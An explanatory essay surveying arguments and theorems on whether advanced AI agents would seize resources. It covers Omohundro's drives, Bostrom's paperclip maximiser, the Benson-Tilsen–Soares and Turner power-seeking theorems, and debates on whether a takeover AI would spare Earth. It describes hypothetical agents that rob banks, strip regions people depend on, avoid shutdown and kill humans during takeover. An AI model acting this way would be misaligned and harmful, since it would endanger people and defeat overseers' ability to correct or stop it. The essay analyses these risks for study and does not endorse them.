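# Do Physical and Economic Limits Bound Resource Acquisition by Advanced Agents?

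## Why agents are expected to gather resources, and what a limit could change

In the theory of artificial intelligence, resource acquisition is an agent's gathering of energy, matter, computing power, money or territory as a means to some other goal. An agent is any system that chooses actions for their expected effect on the world, and a resource is anything that lets an agent do more. Many writers on AI risk expect capable agents to gather resources on a large scale almost regardless of their goals. People depend on the same land, metals and sunlight, so if these writers are right, even an agent with a harmless-sounding goal could leave people with very little. Whether they are right depends partly on limits that the short version of the argument leaves out. Resources take effort to get, they arrive at a limited rate, they run out, and past some point more of them may not be much use.

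### The argument in its original form

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it leads to a final goal. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for most people. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses this example to show that people need no special urge to file taxes. They have reason enough to file because not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of whatever else they care about. Since this is true of people with very different lives, filing taxes is a *convergent* instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for very many different final goals. The claim about advanced agents is that energy, matter and computing power are useful in this way to nearly all of them.

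*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, including self-protection and resource acquisition. The argument for resource acquisition starts from the premise that all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Instrumental convergence* quotes the argument's central claim: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources."

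*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. It also prefers to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that it makes no difference whether such a system is built from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, as long as it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

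The example people remember comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (a system that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field) whose designers mistakenly gave it the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It does this without hostility to anyone, because it can use any matter to pursue its goal.

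By 2012 Bostrom had turned the example into a general thesis. He gives two reasons to expect that a superintelligence without rivals would want much more than the computers it runs on, even though much human accumulation serves social ends such as status and influence. First, with mature technology an agent could convert raw matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thinking, backup systems and defences, and such projects could use up far more than one planet. Second, getting more resources would take far less effort. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from local materials, it needs only one successful launch, and the copies can gather the rest. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that plan how best to run the planet, and walls to guard it.

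### From useful to pursued

Bostrom defines convergent instrumental goals as those that would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying" that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Applied to resources, this definition moves from the claim that resources would help agents to the claim that agents will pursue them. The second claim needs more support than usefulness alone can give.

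To predict what an agent will do, one has to compare an action with the best alternative, not just with doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who wants to reach San Francisco. Buying a plane ticket for $20,000 would be better than staying at home, but someone else sells one for $400, and the money saved could go to the traveller's other goals. Arbital argues that "acquire resources" passes this stricter test because the description is so broad. It is hard to imagine a way of making the most paperclips without ever acquiring more resources. The narrower description "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" would probably fail the test.

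Arbital also gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use every joule of energy available: for every plan the agent could follow, there must be another plan that uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. Utility is a number scoring how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals, and expected utility is the average score, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The condition is more demanding than it looks, because the second plan must still be better after accounting for the resources used to collect the extra joule. A joule that takes two joules to collect does not satisfy it. According to Arbital, the condition holds for the goals of making paperclips, making diamonds and keeping a button pressed as long as possible. Arbital makes an exception for agents with bounded tasks and a penalty on their impact, which would take only the minimum they need, but describes few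 possible agents as likely to be like that unless somebody deliberately builds them that way.

Some philosophers doubt that agents will pursue resources just because resources are useful. Gallow observes that Bostrom counsels humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means, and tests this confidence about means on an imaginary agent whose desires are entirely unknown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. In Tarsney's formal framework, power, which includes resources, survival and information, is a convergent instrumental goal. But an observer who doesn't know an agent's final goals often cannot say which of its options gives more power. For example, whether a copper mine gives more power than a ten-year head start may depend on what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for agents with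 a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Several theorems prove versions of the claim within particular mathematical models, each with its own assumptions about goals and surroundings.

What almost all of these discussions leave in the background is price.

### When one more unit is worth getting

In ordinary economics, an agent keeps acquiring a useful resource until the marginal return, the extra benefit from one more unit, falls to the marginal cost, which is what the agent gives up to get, hold and use that unit. Under Omohundro's closely related "resource balance principle", a rational system divides its resources among its parts so that a little more would add equally to expected utility in any of them, since otherwise it could gain by moving resources from one part to another. The acquisition rule follows if acquiring more resources is treated as one of the parts. For example,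 an agent that makes paperclips would build new power plants only while that was a better use of its steel than making paperclips.

If *B(q)* is the benefit of holding *q* units and *C(q)* is the full cost, the agent maximises the net gain *B(q)* − *C(q)*. If the marginal benefit *B′(q)* falls as *q* grows, and the marginal cost *C′(q)* doesn't fall faster, the maximum lies where *B′(q)* = *C′(q)*.

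A paperclip maker with ten years to run could build solar collectors. Each collector uses steel and machine time that would otherwise make 200 clips. The first collector powers the best machines and later ones power worse machines, so each adds fewer clips than the one before.

| Collectors built | Extra clips from the latest | Cost of the latest, in clips | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 200 | 500 |
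| 2 | 500 | 200 | 800 |
| 3 | 350 | 200 | 950 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 950 |
| 5 | 120 | 200 | 870 |
| 6 | 60 | 200 | 730 |

The agent stops at three or four collectors, because the fourth returns exactly as much as it uses. A fifth would still be useful, since it would make 120 more clips than an empty plot would. Anyone who looked only at usefulness would wrongly predict that the agent builds it.

The rule gives the point at which the agent should stop building collectors, but the agent needs a separate calculation to decide whether to start. If it first had to spend 1,000 clips on learning to make collectors, its best result would be 950 clips, so it would build none. Bostrom's probes also require nearly all of the investment at the start. This is why he can accept that agents without the technology to acquire resources efficiently may often find it not worth investing anything in expansion,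 and still expect a mature superintelligence to expand without stopping.

Bostrom reasons that acquisition might well continue indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns, because the cost of additional resources would keep declining. But a declining cost is not enough, because it must also stay below the return. If the cost per unit levels off above zero while the return per unit approaches zero, the cost will eventually exceed the return and the agent will stop. Bostrom may be right that expansion would continue, since a probe contains very little matter compared with a star system. That depends on whether cost or return falls faster, which in turn depends on engineering and on the agent's goal.

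### Four things a limit could bound

A limit can affect this calculation through the total resources available, the speed of acquisition, the net gain per unit, or the value of having more.

Suppose first that the paperclip maker's site has room for only two collectors. This bounds the **total** it can acquire. The agent builds two and gains 800 clips, but a third would still add 350, so the agent still wants one. Bostrom accepts a bound of this kind on the largest scale, where colonisation would end once the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried the remaining matter permanently out of reach.

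A bound on **speed** works differently. Suppose the agent can build only one collector every two years, starting immediately, and each collector's output is proportional to the years it runs. The second now runs for eight of the ten years and yields 400 clips, the third runs for six and yields 210, and the fourth would yield 80. The agent stops at three, with a net gain of 710. The speed limit matters here only because of the ten-year deadline. With no deadline and no impatience, the agent would build as many collectors as it would without the limit, but finish later.

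Impatience alone may not stop an agent from expanding either, as Bostrom argues in a note. Suppose an agent discounts the future exponentially, so that a benefit *t* years away counts for only *dᵗ* of its full value, with *d* below 1. Because nothing travels faster than light, the agent's resources can grow only polynomially, roughly as a power of elapsed time, so the present value of far-off gains shrinks towards zero. But the present cost of a probe launched in year *t* shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio of yield to cost is the same for every launch year. Discounting then matters only through the wait between launch and payoff. If the wait is *L* years, the yield times *dᴸ* has to exceed the cost. At a discount of 1 per cent a year and a wait of 500 years, the yield must be about 150 times the cost, which would be hard for a mining company to achieve but probably easy for a probe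 that captures a star.

The **net gain** per unit is what the resource yields minus everything spent to get, hold and use it. If each collector cost 400 clips instead of 200, the agent would stop at two and end up with 400. Other agents can add to these costs, as building materials do. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies this reasoning to conflict between AI systems and humanity. Whether an AI attacks depends mainly on how its expected utility from cooperating compares with its expected utility from fighting. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is therefore less dangerous than the analysis of very powerful systems suggests, because its lower odds of winning also give it less reason to attack. Keeping a resource has costs too. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements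 itself there and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs much.

Finally, a limit can bound the **value of having more**. If the paperclip maker only has to fill an order for 800 clips, it builds two collectors and has no use for a third. Its goal is then a saturating goal, one whose achievement approaches a maximum so that further resources add less and less. (Such goals restrain less than one might hope when resources are free: Bostrom's agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check and recheck its count.)

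In three of these cases the agent stops at two collectors, but the cases differ in how much it would spend to get a neighbour's collector. If the order is filled, it would spend nothing. If the site is full, it would spend up to 350 clips, whether to buy the collector or to take it by force. If building has become too expensive, the neighbour's collector is again worth 350 clips to the agent, so the agent leaves it alone only if taking it would use more than that. A limit on supply, or on the agent's own means of production, can therefore make other people's property more attractive to the agent.

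### Bounded, harmless, self-defeating

Writers may cite limits to support any of three conclusions, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

Acquisition is *bounded* if it stops somewhere. Nearly everyone agrees that it would, since even Bostrom's colonising superintelligence eventually stops. But the limit could be very high. Arbital supposes, for the sake of argument, that the matter and energy of the reachable stars would make 10⁵⁵ paperclips. A limit that high would not reassure anyone living within the agent's reach.

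Whether a limit on acquisition makes an agent harmless to others depends on what they need and whether the agent takes it from them. An agent that stops at three collectors does no harm in a valley with room for twenty, but it does if the valley has room for only four and the neighbours need two. Calculations about the agent alone therefore can't show whether its limit is harmless. Location may matter more than quantity. An agent that follows the marginal rule first takes the units that are easiest to obtain, and for an agent built on Earth, many of those are likely to be on Earth, where people are already using them. It could stop after taking a tiny fraction of the solar system's matter and still have taken everything that people live on.

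Acquisition is *self-defeating* when it serves the agent's final goal less well than stopping earlier would have. The fifth collector is a mild example, since it cuts the net gain from 950 clips to 870. If the seventh to tenth collectors added 40 clips between them, an agent that built all ten would finish with 30 fewer clips than if it had built none. But an agent that knew these figures would have stopped at four. High costs alone therefore reduce how much an agent acquires. For the agent to go past the stopping point, it must also misjudge the costs, or they must appear only after it has committed itself. Bostrom holds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons. If so, misjudgement becomes a weaker ground for predicting self-defeat as agents become more capable.

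Rivalry is a harder case. Two agents may each build ten collectors because the other is doing so, even though both would have more clips if both had stopped at four. But if either would have lost everything by stopping alone, its own building did not defeat its goal, given what the other was doing. Even when an agent does defeat its own goal by building too much, it can still harm others, since the agent that ends up 30 clips short has still covered ten plots with collectors.

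## A theorem on when taking resources pays

The paperclip maker wanted only clips, so it valued its neighbours' land only as a means of making clips. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this kind of case mathematically. The agent in the model cares about some parts of the universe and can take resources from parts it doesn't care about. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, all of the agent's best plans do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems are not hard and will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But the proof makes the conditions explicit, and one of them concerns the resources the agent uses up in acquiring more.

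### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, such as an asteroid belt or a city, and time into steps. At each step, every region is in some state and the agent has a pool of resources. The agent sends some of these resources to the regions, keeps the rest, and takes one action in each region. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action moves the region into a new state and returns a set of resources, which can be larger or smaller than the set the agent sent. The returned resources and the ones it kept form its pool for the next step. A plan ends when the agent halts in every region, which requires no resources.

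Technology counts as a resource too. A furnace, for example, lets the agent turn ore into steel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by giving the agent's actions no effect in distant regions until it has obtained and spent the resources the journey requires.

The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. If region *i* ends in state *sᵢ* and *Uᵢ* is the agent's scoring rule for that region, its utility is

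*U* = *U₁*(*s₁*) + *U₂*(*s₂*) + … + *Uₙ*(*sₙ*).

The agent follows a plan with the highest total its resources allow. Several plans can tie for that total, and these ties matter for the theorems.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of the region the same score. Its actions there can't change its utility directly, so its only reason to act there is to get resources to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether such an agent would leave the region alone, because several writers had suggested that a powerful AI with no interest in people would ignore them.

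### Cheap lunches and three theorems

A *null action* returns at most the resources the agent put in. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region in which every step returns at least everything the agent put in, and at least one step returns more. The definition is meant to cover things like solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

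The paper's definition of a cheap lunch is stricter than its example. Each step has to return everything the agent put in, so a panel that takes two years to produce the energy used to build it qualifies only if building it and recovering that energy count as a single step. Trading steel for energy that the agent values more doesn't qualify, because the agent has to get back the same resources it put in. The theorems cover the easy cases, in which the agent ends up with more of some resource and no less of any other, so no resource has to be weighed against another.

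A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan doesn't need there. Theorem 1 states that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal plan is compatible with a cheap lunch in it, then there is an optimal plan that takes resources from the region. If the original plan took nothing from the region, adding the cheap lunch changes nothing in the other regions, and the agent is indifferent to this one, so the new plan scores the same as the original.

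This conclusion is weak because the plan that takes the resources may only tie with a plan that leaves them, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to pick one over the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore conclude only that taking resources is hard to rule out. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so where one exists, their conclusion holds whatever else the agent wants.

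Theorem 2 extends the conclusion from some optimal plan to every optimal plan, but adds the condition that the resources must let the agent score higher in the other regions. Let *u* be the best score the agent can get in those regions without resources from region *i*. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and a cheap lunch there would supply what it needs for a plan *b* that scores more than *u* in the other regions. Then every optimal plan takes resources from region *i*.

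This holds because the agent can combine the cheap lunch in region *i* with plan *b* everywhere else, since the lunch supplies what *b* needs and uses nothing that *b* needs at the same time. The combined plan scores *U*(*b*) + *k*, where *k* is the fixed score of region *i*. If a plan gets nothing new out of region *i*, the agent could have carried out the rest of it without region *i*, so the rest scores at most *u* and the whole plan scores at most *u* + *k*. That is less than *U*(*b*) + *k*, so the plan is not optimal. For example, if the agent can reach 40 without the region's resources and 50 with them, and the region always scores 7, then a plan that takes nothing scores at most 47, while the combined plan scores 57.

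The conclusion of Theorem 2 is only that the agent takes at least one resource-producing action in the region. A single harvest would satisfy this, and so would a purchase, if buying from the inhabitants brought in more than force would. The stronger claim in the paper's introduction, that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", needs a further argument that taking more remains worthwhile until nothing is left. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar objection to the wider literature. Most people pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents will pursue resources to that last degree, not just to some degree.

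Theorem 3 relaxes the assumption that the agent is indifferent to region *i*. Let Δ be the gap between the best and the worst score the agent could give the region. If plan *b* beats *u* by more than Δ, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region. For example, if Δ is 5 points, the agent will take from the region to gain 10 points elsewhere. If Δ is 20 points, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do, and its choice depends on how much damage the taking would do. Even when Δ is very small, the theorem doesn't apply if the gain is smaller still.

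### Burning bits

The paper illustrates the theorem with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's count multiplied by a weight.

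Suppose region *h* has 100 bits and a weight of zero, so the agent is indifferent to it. Ten other regions hold 1,000 bits between them, all of them 0, and each region has a weight of one. Without touching *h*, the agent can burn 500 of those zeros for the energy to turn the other 500 into 1s. If it also burns the 100 bits in *h*, it can use that energy to turn 100 zeros into 1s, then burn 450 of the remaining 900 to convert the other 450, for a total of 550. Any plan that leaves even one bit of *h* unburned produces fewer 1s, so every optimal plan burns all of *h*.

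Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general version. If the agent cares about all the other regions, and these contain at least *m* zeros, every optimal plan burns all the bits in *h* or all but one. A plan that leaves two bits in *h* unburned can always be improved. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could have burned one of the two bits and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit that it valued. It could have burned one of the two bits in *h* instead and, if the bit it saved was a 0, used the energy from the other to turn it into a 1.

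Now suppose that 970 of the 1,000 bits elsewhere are already 1s, leaving 30 zeros. The agent needs 30 units of energy to finish, which it gets by burning 30 bits in *h*. The other 70 bits in *h* have no further use. Some optimal plans burn them, since burning them carries no penalty, and others leave them alone. Theorem 2 covers the first 30 bits, and Theorem 1 covers the remaining 70.

Under the original rules, burning a bit uses up none of the energy it yields. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares then directed, adds the condition that the usefulness of the resources must outweigh what it takes to extract them. To see how extraction losses affect the result, suppose each bit burned in *h* uses up *c* units of the energy it yields, leaving 1 − *c*.

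| Zeros elsewhere | Cost *c* per bit | Zeros turned into 1s without *h* | With *h* | Fewest bits of *h* an optimal plan burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 550 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 500 | 530 | 100 |
| 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| 1,000 or 30 | 1 | 500 or 15 | no change | 0 |

If burning a bit takes 0.4 units of energy, the agent with 1,000 zeros to convert gains less from the region but still strips it completely. With only 30 zeros to convert, the agent strips more of the region than before, because it must burn 50 bits to get the energy it previously got from 30. At 0.7 units per bit, it would have to burn all 100. The region is protected only once burning a bit takes at least 1 unit. At exactly 1, burning yields no net energy, so the agent has no reason to do it. Above 1, burning loses energy, and no optimal plan in either example touches the region.

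If some bits took more energy to extract than others, the agent would strip only part of the region. Suppose the first bit took almost no energy, the last took 2 units, and the amount rose evenly in between. An agent with 1,000 zeros to convert would then strip about half the region and stop. The same marginal rule applies here, with energy in place of clips.

### When the agent cares about the region

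Giving region *h* a positive weight doesn't make the agent leave it alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent then turns every 0 in *h*, except possibly one, into a 1 or burns it for energy. A larger weight means more 1s and fewer burned bits. If the region stands for the Earth, its inhabitants have their own preferences about how it is arranged, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an extreme arrangement chosen by someone else is unlikely to satisfy those preferences.

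Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the results about indifference tell us little new, since we can predict without a theorem that people will grind up coffee beans they care nothing about. Thorstad also objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could make the weight on the human region large. The results would then predict that resources flow into that region from the others. Designers might also cap the agent's utility, or have the agent ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic.

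A bound on utility could work in the way Thorstad suggests. If everything outside the human region could never add more than Δ to the agent's score, no plan would meet the condition of Theorem 3. The large weight is less reassuring. In the Bit Universe it leads to more 1s, which helps the inhabitants only if they want 1s. It protects people to the extent that the agent's scoring rule for their region resembles their own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would accept much of this, because they name two remedies themselves: not building powerful maximisers, and giving them goals with the right incentives towards the places where people live. The disagreement is mostly about how hard these remedies are to carry out, which the theorems don't address.

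### What the model treats as free

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources are never detrimental, because they can only add to what an agent is able to do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of the ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe, give the inequality behind this thought and the conditions it needs. Let *P₁* be the set of plans open to an agent, let *P₂* be a larger set that contains all of *P₁*, and let *V* be the expected value of a plan. Then

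best *V* in *P₂* ≥ best *V* in *P₁*,

provided that the old plans remain available, keep their values and cost nothing extra. An agent can always ignore the new plans, so having them can't hurt. They may not help either. If an agent's best plan is worth 10, a new plan worth 3 leaves the best at 10, while a new plan worth 12 raises it to 12.

Acquiring resources in practice usually violates the proviso. Suppose the plan worth 12 requires a mine, and digging the mine uses up materials worth 3 to every plan. The best old plan is now worth 7 and the new one is worth 9, so the agent has more options but is worse off than when its best plan was worth 10. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that acquiring a resource may also take time, change the environment or provoke responses, and that a fair comparison has to include all of these effects. The inequality also does not show that a trained system would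 use its extra options well.

The regional model's definition leaves out most of these costs. It includes no upkeep, such as repairing machines or guarding warehouses, because any resources the agent keeps carry over to the next step undiminished.

The model also has no penalty for delay. It scores a plan only by its final state and allows any finite number of steps, so a million-step plan ranks above a ten-step plan if it ends one point higher. An agent with a deadline would turn down many chances to gain resources that the model counts as worth taking.

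In the theorem's model, no rival holds resources or makes plans of its own. A region's state can include people, and its response to the agent's action can include theirs, but that response can't extend beyond the region. The people there could destroy whatever the agent sends but couldn't reach what it keeps back or owns elsewhere, so the agent never risks more than it sends.

The agent also finds the best of all feasible plans without using any time or computing power, an ability the authors describe as more or less omniscience. They expect that a powerful system that only approximates this ability would also strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but they acknowledge that the model doesn't show when a limited agent would start doing so.

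Most of these omissions make acquisition look better than it is, because including them would turn some net gains in resources into net losses. But the theorem also leaves out some reasons to acquire resources. A rival can make it more urgent to take a resource first, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that an agent with limited reasoning would have reasons to acquire that an omniscient one lacks, such as wanting more computing power.

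### Would abundance elsewhere spare the Earth?

Some writers expect that powerful AI systems will not come into conflict with people because resources are so plentiful elsewhere. Tipler (2015) argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* that humans are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around a small planet, while AI systems will have the entire universe to expand into. They "will leave the Earth, and never look back", much as most people's ancestors left the East African Rift Valley. But Tipler also allows that AI systems may take the Moon and Mars apart, and gives no reason based on abundance why they would spare the Earth.

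Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundant energy elsewhere is not enough to make an indifferent agent leave the Earth alone. Computers may be easier to cool in space, and sunlight easier to harvest in the asteroid belt, but an agent could harvest the Earth as well. It would leave the Earth alone only if taking the Earth's resources used more resources than it yielded. They find that implausible because each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds on average another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, and because people already extract a surplus from the land with much weaker technology.

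The sunlight figure supports the reply more than the chemical energy figure does, because the chemical energy is a one-off stock equal to about ten days of sunlight. Nearly all the lasting value is therefore in the land as a place for collectors. Sunlight there averages about 116 watts per square metre, and a panel in space that always faced the Sun would receive more than ten times as much. An agent short of panels would therefore have a reason to put them in space first, but only until the shortage ended. This would delay its use of the Earth without ruling it out. The figures are also gross, and the argument needs net ones.

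The Bit Universe can represent Tipler's claim too, with a small change. The published result assumes that the agent cares about every region except *h*. If there are also ten empty regions of 100 bits each that it doesn't care about, and again 1,000 zeros to convert, the empty regions supply all the energy the agent can use, and some optimal plans never touch *h*. With only five empty regions, the agent converts 750 zeros if it leaves *h* alone and 800 if it doesn't, so it strips *h* as before. An agent may therefore leave a region alone when resources are abundant, but only if there is enough elsewhere for every use it has for them, and no amount is enough for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible.

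Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues against Tipler's view by comparing sunlight to money. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with a Dyson shell, an array of collectors that captures its whole output, leaving a hole for the Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could certainly afford to give someone $77, but his wealth is no reason to expect it from him. In Yudkowsky's view, whether he would give it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

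Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument assumes some superintelligence will want all the sunlight, when every one of them might be content with a few gigawatts. One of his reasons for the assumption is that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, it would count the AI as a failure and build another. This makes it likely that developers will keep trying to build more ambitious systems, but it doesn't show that an ambitious system must have a goal that no amount of energy can satisfy.

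The Dyson shell also shows a limitation of the regional model, in which an agent can harm the Earth only by acting in the Earth's region. A real agent could darken the planet by building between it and the Sun. Once collectors surround the Sun, leaving people alone takes deliberate effort. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes two of the difficulties. Collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth is would naturally orbit faster, so a gap that kept pace with the Earth would be hard to maintain. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation that could cook the planet unless the agent aimed it elsewhere.

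The agent may have to give up more sunlight than this, because 4.5 parts in ten billion counts only the light that reaches the Earth. The Sun is a wide disc, and a gap at Mercury's distance that left the whole disc visible from the Earth would take up about 14 millionths of the shell. The agent would then lose some 30,000 times as much light, unless other collectors farther out caught what missed the planet. Even without those collectors, it would keep more than 99.99 per cent of the sunlight.

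Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which warns that the subject is very speculative, counters that extremely slight concern for human survival could be enough to stop an AI's industrial expansion from killing people, because the AI would give up so little by keeping them alive. That concern might come from the AI's own preferences or from other parties willing to compensate it. The main sacrifice would be delay, since the AI would expand its industry more slowly if it had to avoid wrecking people's habitat. The delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Preserving the Earth itself would mean giving up more than just keeping people alive, but still probably less than a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually reach.

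Under Theorem 3, the gain from using up the Earth is so small that a tiny Δ exceeds it. Yudkowsky's analogy is compatible with this because it concerns an agent with no wish at all to spend the $77. Both sides agree that abundance does not restrain a completely indifferent agent that always has a use for more, but they disagree about how likely complete indifference is. Redwood Research estimates that, if misaligned AI systems have taken over, there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that they are at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, and around a 70 per cent chance that they have this motivation and it is sufficient. Yudkowsky holds that nobody can currently train such concern into a superintelligence, and If Anyone Builds It adds that an AI whose preferences did involve humans would probably not treat them well. Physical and economic limits do not settle this disagreement, because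 it is about the minds of systems that nobody has yet built.

An agent that cares slightly about people might also protect them less than they would hope. Keeping eight billion human bodies running takes about 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each, which is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Redwood Research notes that such an agent could move people into shelters and still boil the oceans.

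Shulman's comparison of fighting with cooperating applies here too, since a small expected loss from conflict could deter an agent, as slight concern for people could. If taking the Earth gained an agent a billionth of its eventual resources, an expected loss of two billionths from human resistance would outweigh the gain even if the agent cared nothing for people. Resistance deters the agent only while people can still impose such a loss, and an agent still fighting for control might find that killing people made its victory more secure.

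The claim that an agent would lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth also depends on the agent being able to wait without losing much. Redwood Research lists impatience among the cases where slight concern for people would not be enough, along with error and an industrial race between AI systems that cannot coordinate. An agent loses very little from a month's delay when the material will still be there afterwards. In a race, rivals could claim the material during that month, and the AI that paused for the sake of people could lose a substantial fraction of everything it would otherwise have had.

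## Theorems about keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent with a fixed scoring rule and no penalty for delay. Another family of theorems concerns what is optimal for most possible goals in a given environment, and includes a parameter for how much the agent discounts delayed rewards. The first of these papers, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it best to keep a range of options open. Energy and money usually widen an agent's options, so the result seems to support the case for resource acquisition, though how far depends on what the agent must give up to get those options.

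### Counting goals at a fork

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the current state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a reward, and the list of rewards, called a reward function, represents the agent's goal. As in Bostrom's note on impatience, the agent discounts later rewards exponentially, multiplying them by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 90 per cent at γ = 0.99. A low discount factor can represent impatience. It can also represent danger, since an agent that faces a 10 per cent chance of destruction at every step should discount as if γ were 0.9.

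Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best value the agent could attain from it, averaged over a range of reward functions. They leave out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the average so that it stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets 2/3, and one that can choose among three gets 3/4.

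A small example shows why most goals favour the branch with more options. An agent has time to build one structure, which will stand forever. It can build a bridge, or open a quarry, which destroys the bridge site but lets it build a dam or a tower. One structure earns it 10 points a year, another earns 5 and the third earns nothing. Each of the six ways to assign these numbers is a possible goal.

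| Bridge | Dam | Tower | Better choice if the quarry is free | Better choice if the quarry takes 7 years, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Bridge | Bridge |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Bridge | Bridge |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Quarry | Bridge |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Quarry | Bridge |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Quarry | Quarry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Quarry | Quarry |

If the quarry costs nothing and causes no delay, four of the six goals favour it. The proof by Turner and colleagues generalises this count. Swapping the rewards of the bridge and the dam turns any goal that favours the bridge into one that favours the quarry, and different starting goals give different results. So at least as many goals favour the quarry as favour the bridge. The same argument works for any list of rewards if the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one and the agent can't enter either branch by another route.

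Turner and colleagues stress the application to shutdown most. A machine that has been switched off is stuck in one state, while a running machine can reach many. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal under most reward functions when the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues do not prove that agents gather resources, but they conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

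### Delay, fees and the discount factor

The last column of the table shows how a delay can reverse which option is better for more of the goals. If the agent earns nothing during the seven years it takes to open the quarry, the dam's 10 points a year are worth only 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of what they would be worth immediately. That is slightly less than the value of getting 5 points a year from the bridge now. The quarry is then the better choice only for the two goals for which the bridge is worthless.

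In general, an agent with a 5-point bridge should wait *d* years for a 10-point structure only if γᵈ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.99 it would wait up to 68 years, and at γ = 0.999 up to 692. The gap between the rewards also matters. If the best structure earned 10 points and the second-best 9, a two-year delay would be enough to reverse the count at γ = 0.9.

A fee works in a similar way. Ten points a year forever are worth 100 points today at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.99, so a fixed fee matters less to a more patient agent.

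| γ | Delay | Fee in points, paid now | Value of the quarry if it leads to 10 points a year | Value of a 5-point bridge | Goals favouring the quarry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
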